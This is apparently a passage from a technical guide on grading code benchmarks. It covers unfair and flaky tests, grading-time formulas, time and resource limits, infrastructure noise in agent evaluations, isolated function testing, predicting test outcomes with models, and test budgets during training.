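Most repository tasks don't have such a complete specification. An outside test for pylint-4551 could avoid depending on the function's name by running pyreverse on the example class and reading the diagram. But the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`, so a test that required that exact text could reject a diagram showing `a : str`. Libraries are also harder to test from the outside, because other programs use them by calling their functions. Li, Ahmed and colleagues exclude programs with graphical interfaces and libraries that must be called from a particular language.

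### Trying the tests on several correct solutions

Benchmark builders can also look for unfair tests by running them on correct solutions that other people wrote independently. A test that wrongly rejects 10% of correct programs has about a 41% chance of rejecting at least one of five such solutions, and about a 96% chance with thirty. Solutions that copy the reference's approach are much less useful, because they are likely to pass for the same reason the reference does. PROBE's rewritten gold patches, described in the previous section, have this weakness.

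*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to tests written by coding agents. The researchers collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 repository tasks, removing near-duplicates to keep the patches varied. Each agent wrote tests for every task, and the researchers ran each task's tests on all of its patches.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected an average of 88.6% of the incorrect patches, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. Sol's tests failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch in 59.3% of tasks, but they also classified every other patch correctly in only 9.2%. A benchmark that checked new tests only against the original code and the gold patch would miss most of these errors.

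In one example, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. Sol wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch. However, the test also required an error when the setting was empty. The issue did not include this requirement, so a correct patch failed the test.

A repository task usually has only one human fix, so Lu, Wang and colleagues used patches written by models and counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. They tried to exclude tasks with unfair official tests, but any that remained would give some patches the wrong label. In the Caddy task, the official tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue doesn't specify. Sol's test ignored the order and accepted a patch that the official tests reject. *SWEPatchTest* counts this as a mistake by Sol, but the patch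 may be correct.

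## Execution time, time limits and unstable tests

Most ways of reducing grading errors take more computing time, because they add tests, try independent solutions or repeat runs. A simple formula gives the time needed to grade a model on a benchmark:

time = P × S × (u + n × t) / W

P is the number of problems, S the number of samples per problem and W the number of parallel workers. Each candidate takes u seconds to set up, for example to start Python and load libraries, and then runs n tests of t seconds each.

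HumanEval+, the expanded version of HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 764.1 tests each. With 200 samples per problem, a grader must check 32,800 candidates and run about 25 million tests. The reduced suite, which keeps the tests that best catch known errors, averages 16.1 tests per problem and needs about 528,000 test runs, 47 times fewer.

The running time falls by much less. According to the documentation for EvalPlus, the software that grades HumanEval+, the full 25 million test runs take 2 to 10 minutes on 64 workers, and the reduced suite is only "23+%" faster.

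Set-up time is one reason. The table applies the formula to the same 32,800 candidates and 64 workers, assuming for illustration that set-up takes 0.3 seconds per candidate.

| Time per test | Full suite | Reduced suite | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 3.2 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 20% |
| 1 millisecond | 9.1 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 70% |
| 10 milliseconds | 68 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 94% |

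In the top row, the 764 tests take 0.08 seconds and the set-up takes 0.3 seconds, so removing every test would save only a fifth of the time. HumanEval's functions are short, and many of their tests probably take well under a millisecond.

Some execution time doesn't depend on the number of candidates. In a sample run in EvalPlus's documentation, running the reference solutions to get the expected outputs took 15 seconds, while testing GPT-4's 164 answers took about 3 seconds.

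Repository tasks need much more set-up. Each SWE-bench task has its own Docker image, a stored copy of the project with the libraries it needs. Epoch AI published 2,290 of these images so that evaluators can download them instead of rebuilding them for every run. Stored images also make grades more repeatable, because most of SWE-bench's build files don't fix library versions, so an image built next year may differ from one built today.

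Adding workers helps only if the grading program can use them. FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks that involve adding features to Python projects, came with a program that ran one task at a time. According to the Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026), a single experiment could take almost a week.

### Stopping at the first failure

One failed test is enough to reject a candidate, so the grader can stop at the first failure without changing the grade. EvalPlus does this by default. This shortens grading for wrong candidates, but the grader must still run every test on correct ones.

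Suppose grading stops at the first failed test, and each test has an independent 10% chance of catching a wrong candidate. The grader then runs about ten tests on average for a wrong candidate and all 764 for a correct one.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Average tests per candidate | Test runs for 32,800 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 161 | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 387 | 12.7 million |
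| 90% | 689 | 22.6 million |

Grading therefore takes longer as models improve. Early stopping also helps explain why the reduced HumanEval+ suite saves so little time, since most wrong candidates fail early in the full suite too.

An incorrect candidate that never finishes is slow to grade, because the grader has to wait for the time limit. The grader waits only once if it stops at the first failed test. Running 764 tests with a one-second limit for each could take almost 13 minutes for one such candidate.

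The order of the tests affects the time but not the grade, as long as the tests don't share files or other data. Suppose test A takes 0.1 seconds and catches 20% of wrong candidates, while test B takes 10 seconds and catches 60%. If the two catch errors independently and grading stops at the first failure, a wrong candidate takes an average of 0.1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.1 seconds with A first, and 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 10.04 seconds with B first. For independent tests, the fastest order starts with the highest chance of failing divided by running time. When two tests catch the same mistakes, running one right after the other helps little, because the second rarely catches a candidate that passed the first. A benchmark builder can estimate each test's chance of failing from earlier models' wrong answers.

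Stopping early leaves no results for the later tests. Liu and colleagues needed complete results to build the reduced suite, because they had to find which tests caught which wrong answers. Complete results can also reveal an unfair test, since many candidates may fail that test and pass all the others.

### Time limits as part of the grade

A grader needs a time limit to deal with programs that never finish, but the limit also rejects programs that are correct and slow. EvalPlus' *Program Execution* gives this rule:

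limit = max(1 second, 4 × the reference solution's time)

EvalPlus lets a candidate run for up to ten times as long as the reference solution if the reference takes 0.1 seconds, but only four times as long if it takes 2 seconds. It also limits each process to 4 GB of memory by default. A candidate that exceeds either limit fails.

A time limit based on the reference solution's running time accounts for a slow processor, but not for a machine that becomes busy after the reference is timed. EvalPlus's documentation therefore advises against running 64 workers on a machine with four processor cores. More workers always save time in the cost formula, but on an overloaded machine they can also cause false rejects by slowing correct programs past the time limit.

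The opposite error occurs when a program is too slow for its purpose but the test inputs are too small to show it. Li and colleagues, who built AlphaCode, call these programs "slow positives" and found many of them in CodeContests. The function `common`, which returns the sorted elements that two lists share, could have this body:

```
return sorted({x for x in l1 for y in l2 if x == y})
```

The code compares every element of one list with every element of the other, which takes 16 comparisons for two lists of four numbers and ten billion for two lists of 100,000. For the longer lists, a version that uses Python's set operations would need a few hundred thousand steps plus the sorting. HumanEval's lists are too short to distinguish the two versions by running time.

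Programming contests use large inputs for this reason. One Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reproduce has texts of up to 100,000 characters, a time limit of 2 seconds and a memory limit of 256 MB.

Chambon and colleagues found that the original tests for their contest problems took an average of 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which of two programs looked faster. They generated tests with larger inputs and checked whether correct human solutions differed enough in running time to be ranked. The original tests met this standard for at most 3.8% of problems, and the new tests did for 48.2%.

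Whether a slow program should fail depends on the task. Contest problems specify time limits, so a program that exceeds them should fail. Most HumanEval problems don't specify one, so imposing a strict limit would add an unstated requirement.

### How much the machine changes a score

In an agent benchmark, the model runs commands, installs software and tests its own work before that work is graded. Limits on memory, processor time or total time can therefore affect the candidate solution as well as the tests used to grade it.

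Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, using the same Claude model and the same tasks each time. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the memory and processor capacity that the benchmark recommends, and stopped the task if it went over. The most generous had no cap.

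| Setting | Tasks stopped by infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving tasks up to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that no longer crashed still failed. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must also have helped the model solve tasks. In one task that involves statistical fitting, some models first install several large Python libraries. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that does the calculation with Python's standard library can succeed.

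The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten samples each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of each resource and a separate, higher cut-off, so that a brief peak in memory use doesn't end the task. It also advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the settings match.

These differences are similar in size to ordinary variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run pass@1 could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a larger machine.

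Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of 89 tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Each task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

Faults in the environment can have much larger effects. On FeatBench, the Centre for Software Excellence first measured a score of 21.8% for GPT-5, then 41.0% after repairing missing or mismatched software. The gold patches, which should always pass, passed 37% of the time before the repairs and 83% afterwards.

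### Flaky tests

A flaky test's result can change between runs because of a slow network, a random number, the timing of parallel processes or data left by another test. *SWT-Bench* (2024) gives an example from SWE-bench, where web requests in some Django tests occasionally return a server error unrelated to the patch.

Let f be the chance that a test fails at random on a correct candidate. If the n tests fail independently, the chance of a false reject is

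1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For small values, this is roughly n × f. If f averages 1 in 100,000, a typical SWE-bench task, with about 121 tests, would reject 0.1% of correct candidates, and Astropy's full suite of about 15,700 tests would reject 15%. At 1 in 10,000, these figures would rise to 1.2% and 79%. Running the full suite catches more regressions but requires far more reliable tests.

Flaky tests often fail together, a pattern that *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) studies. If ten tests fail only when the same server is down, they reject no more candidates than one of them would, so the formula overstates the risk.

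Running the gold patch repeatedly measures test instability directly. In ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, the Centre for Software Excellence found that 491 of the 500 gold patches always passed, seven always failed and two failed once. Random failures lowered the score by an average of 0.04 percentage points per run, while the seven permanent failures lowered it by 1.4. FeatBench was far less stable, with only 66 of its 156 gold patches passing all 20 runs even after the first repairs. The group later moved the benchmark to another grading program, fixed the memory settings and kept certain tests from running at the same time, which raised the average pass rate to 95%.

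Benchmark builders usually look for flaky tests by running the suite several times on the reference solution. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) uses three runs, which found between 0 and 16 flaky tests per project. A test that fails in a share r of runs will pass all of R runs with probability (1 − r)ᴿ:

| How often the test fails | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 20 runs | Missed by 100 runs |
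|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 73% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 1% of runs | 97% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Real flaky tests can be just as hard to detect. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, up to 100 times each, and 61 of them never failed. Some may have been flaky only on the earlier study's machines. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that even 20,000 runs are not enough to confidently detect failures as rare as 1 in 10,000 runs.

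Reruns made close together may also share the same conditions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that three runs of the tests for Consul, a networking tool, found 225 flaky tests during an unstable period, while ten runs in a more stable period found 120. About 96% of the project's apparent regressions were false, so the study excluded Consul. Spreading the runs over several days would measure flakiness better than making them all at once.

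Reruns take a long time for large projects. With 500 tasks and half an hour per suite, ten passes take 2,500 hours on one machine. Twenty passes take 5,000 hours, or about 78 hours if split across 64 machines. The benchmark's builders need to do these reruns only once, unless they change the environment.

Rerunning only the tests that matter for a decision takes less computation. Wang and colleagues did this with the few developer tests that accepted SWE-bench patches had failed.

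Graders can also repeat the grading. FeatBench's grading program passed 88% of gold patches without retries and 94% with them. But retries can also let through a wrong candidate that works only some of the time, such as one with a timing bug. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) instead used a majority vote for the 34 problems with flaky tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. It ran the test suite 11 times on each candidate and accepted those that passed at least six runs. If a correct candidate fails 20% of runs, this reduces its chance of being rejected to about 1%, but takes 11 times as much computation.

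Tests written by language models need the same checks. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests for Industrial and Open-Source Database Management* (2026) found 96 flaky tests among those that two models wrote in the database language SQL, and none among the developers' own SQL tests.

### Testing a function outside its project

Much of the running time and instability of repository benchmarks comes from installing and running whole projects. REPOCOD runs only the relevant tests, but it still needs the full project. *RepoST* tests a copy of each function in a separate script, so it doesn't need the rest of the project.

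A language model builds the script by combining the function with the other project code it uses, which is found with a call graph. The model changes as little of the code as possible. It replaces outside services with simple imitations, so a function that calls a paid web service, for example, receives a prepared reply. It also creates any files the function reads. A program then installs any missing packages.

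All the scripts can share one Docker environment, so set-up takes far fewer resources than with a separate image for each task. The method also produced 7,415 usable functions from 1,000 repositories, while R2E's approach of installing whole projects produced 744 from the same repositories.

The main risk is that the copied function behaves differently from the original. For the evaluation set of 296 functions, the researchers kept only copies whose code had the same structure as the original, and required tests that covered every branch. For the larger training set, they also accepted copies that GPT-4o judged equivalent. In a sample of 20, people agreed with GPT-4o on all 13 copies and nine of the ten test sets it had accepted. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

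An imitation service can also be too simple. If the real service sometimes returns an error and the imitation never does, a candidate that can't handle errors will pass.

### Predicting results without running the code

A model can predict test results without running the tests. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to evaluating tests rather than candidates. Its model reads a source file, the file's existing tests and one new test, then predicts whether the new test will run successfully, increase coverage and kill more mutants. The largest version made a set of predictions in under three hours, whereas building and running the projects to get the same information would have taken several days.

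The best version was a smaller model with an average F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect predictor scores 1. On a separate set of tests written by newer models, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. The next table shows the share of GPT-5's tests that were useful, meaning they ran successfully and improved coverage or the mutation score.

| Language | Useful tests, by execution | Useful tests, as predicted |
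|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
| Python | 19% | 28% |
| All three | 36% | 33% |

The overall prediction looks accurate only because an underestimate for Go cancels out overestimates for Java and Python. Such a model could discard unpromising tests before a builder runs the rest, but it could not replace the final run.

Other models judge the candidate code itself. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented in 2026, found that models do poorly on harder problems both when they predict correctness directly and when they write tests. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

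*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared reading code with running it. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one in three ways: at random, by the score of a model that only read the solutions, or by the number of generated tests each solution passed. The table shows how often the chosen solution passed the benchmark's own tests. MBPP+ is another collection of short Python problems with added tests.

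| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Chosen by reading | Chosen by running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, HumanEval+ | 53.6% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | 83.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Llama3-8B, MBPP+ | 49.2% | 48.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP+ | 71.6% | 69.0% | 75.2% |

On MBPP+, choosing by the scores from reading was worse than choosing at random. These models are now old, and a current model would probably judge code much better. But even an accurate judge could make errors that favor certain styles of code, and a benchmark would need test results to detect them.

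### Running tests during training

Reinforcement learning runs tests far more often than a benchmark does, because it needs grades for new candidates at every step. A training run with 10,000 steps and 512 candidates per step would grade over five million candidates, about 156 times as many as a HumanEval run with 200 samples per problem. Early stopping also saves less time as the model improves.

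Speed measurements taken on busy training machines are unreliable. When Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged programs on them, the programs' speed rankings among human solutions shifted by an average of 41.2 percentage points. The researchers moved the tests to separate machines that ran each program in isolation. Unreliable timing matters most when the reward depends on speed, but if there is a time limit, the same delays can also make correct programs fail.

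Many training problems have no tests, so a model has to write them, and these tests are individually unreliable. Ma and colleagues trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests, and a single set from it rejected 39% of correct solutions and accepted 11% of incorrect ones. If ten such sets made independent errors, requiring a solution to pass all ten would reject over 99% of correct solutions. Ma and colleagues therefore choose the solution that passes the most sets. Combining sets this way reduced false rejects to 23% but raised false accepts to 16%.

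More generated tests led to better choices, especially on harder problems, so Ma and colleagues divide a fixed budget unevenly. A small classifier first estimates p, the chance that the model solves a given problem in one attempt. The value of giving b units of computation to that problem is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵇ

A greedy method gives each new unit to the problem where it adds the most. With eight units for two problems, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.1, the easier problem gets three and the harder one gets five. The first three units for the easier problem add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and a fourth would add only 0.0625, less than any of the five units for the harder problem. A nearly impossible problem gets nothing, because even its first unit adds almost nothing.

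The formula gives the chance of at least one correct answer in b attempts, so it only roughly estimates the value of b tests. Still, dividing the computation this way gave better results than dividing the same amount equally, with larger gains on MBPP+ than on the easier HumanEval+. Ma and colleagues tested this method only for choosing among finished solutions. In a training run, p would change as the model learned, so the classifier would need regular updates.
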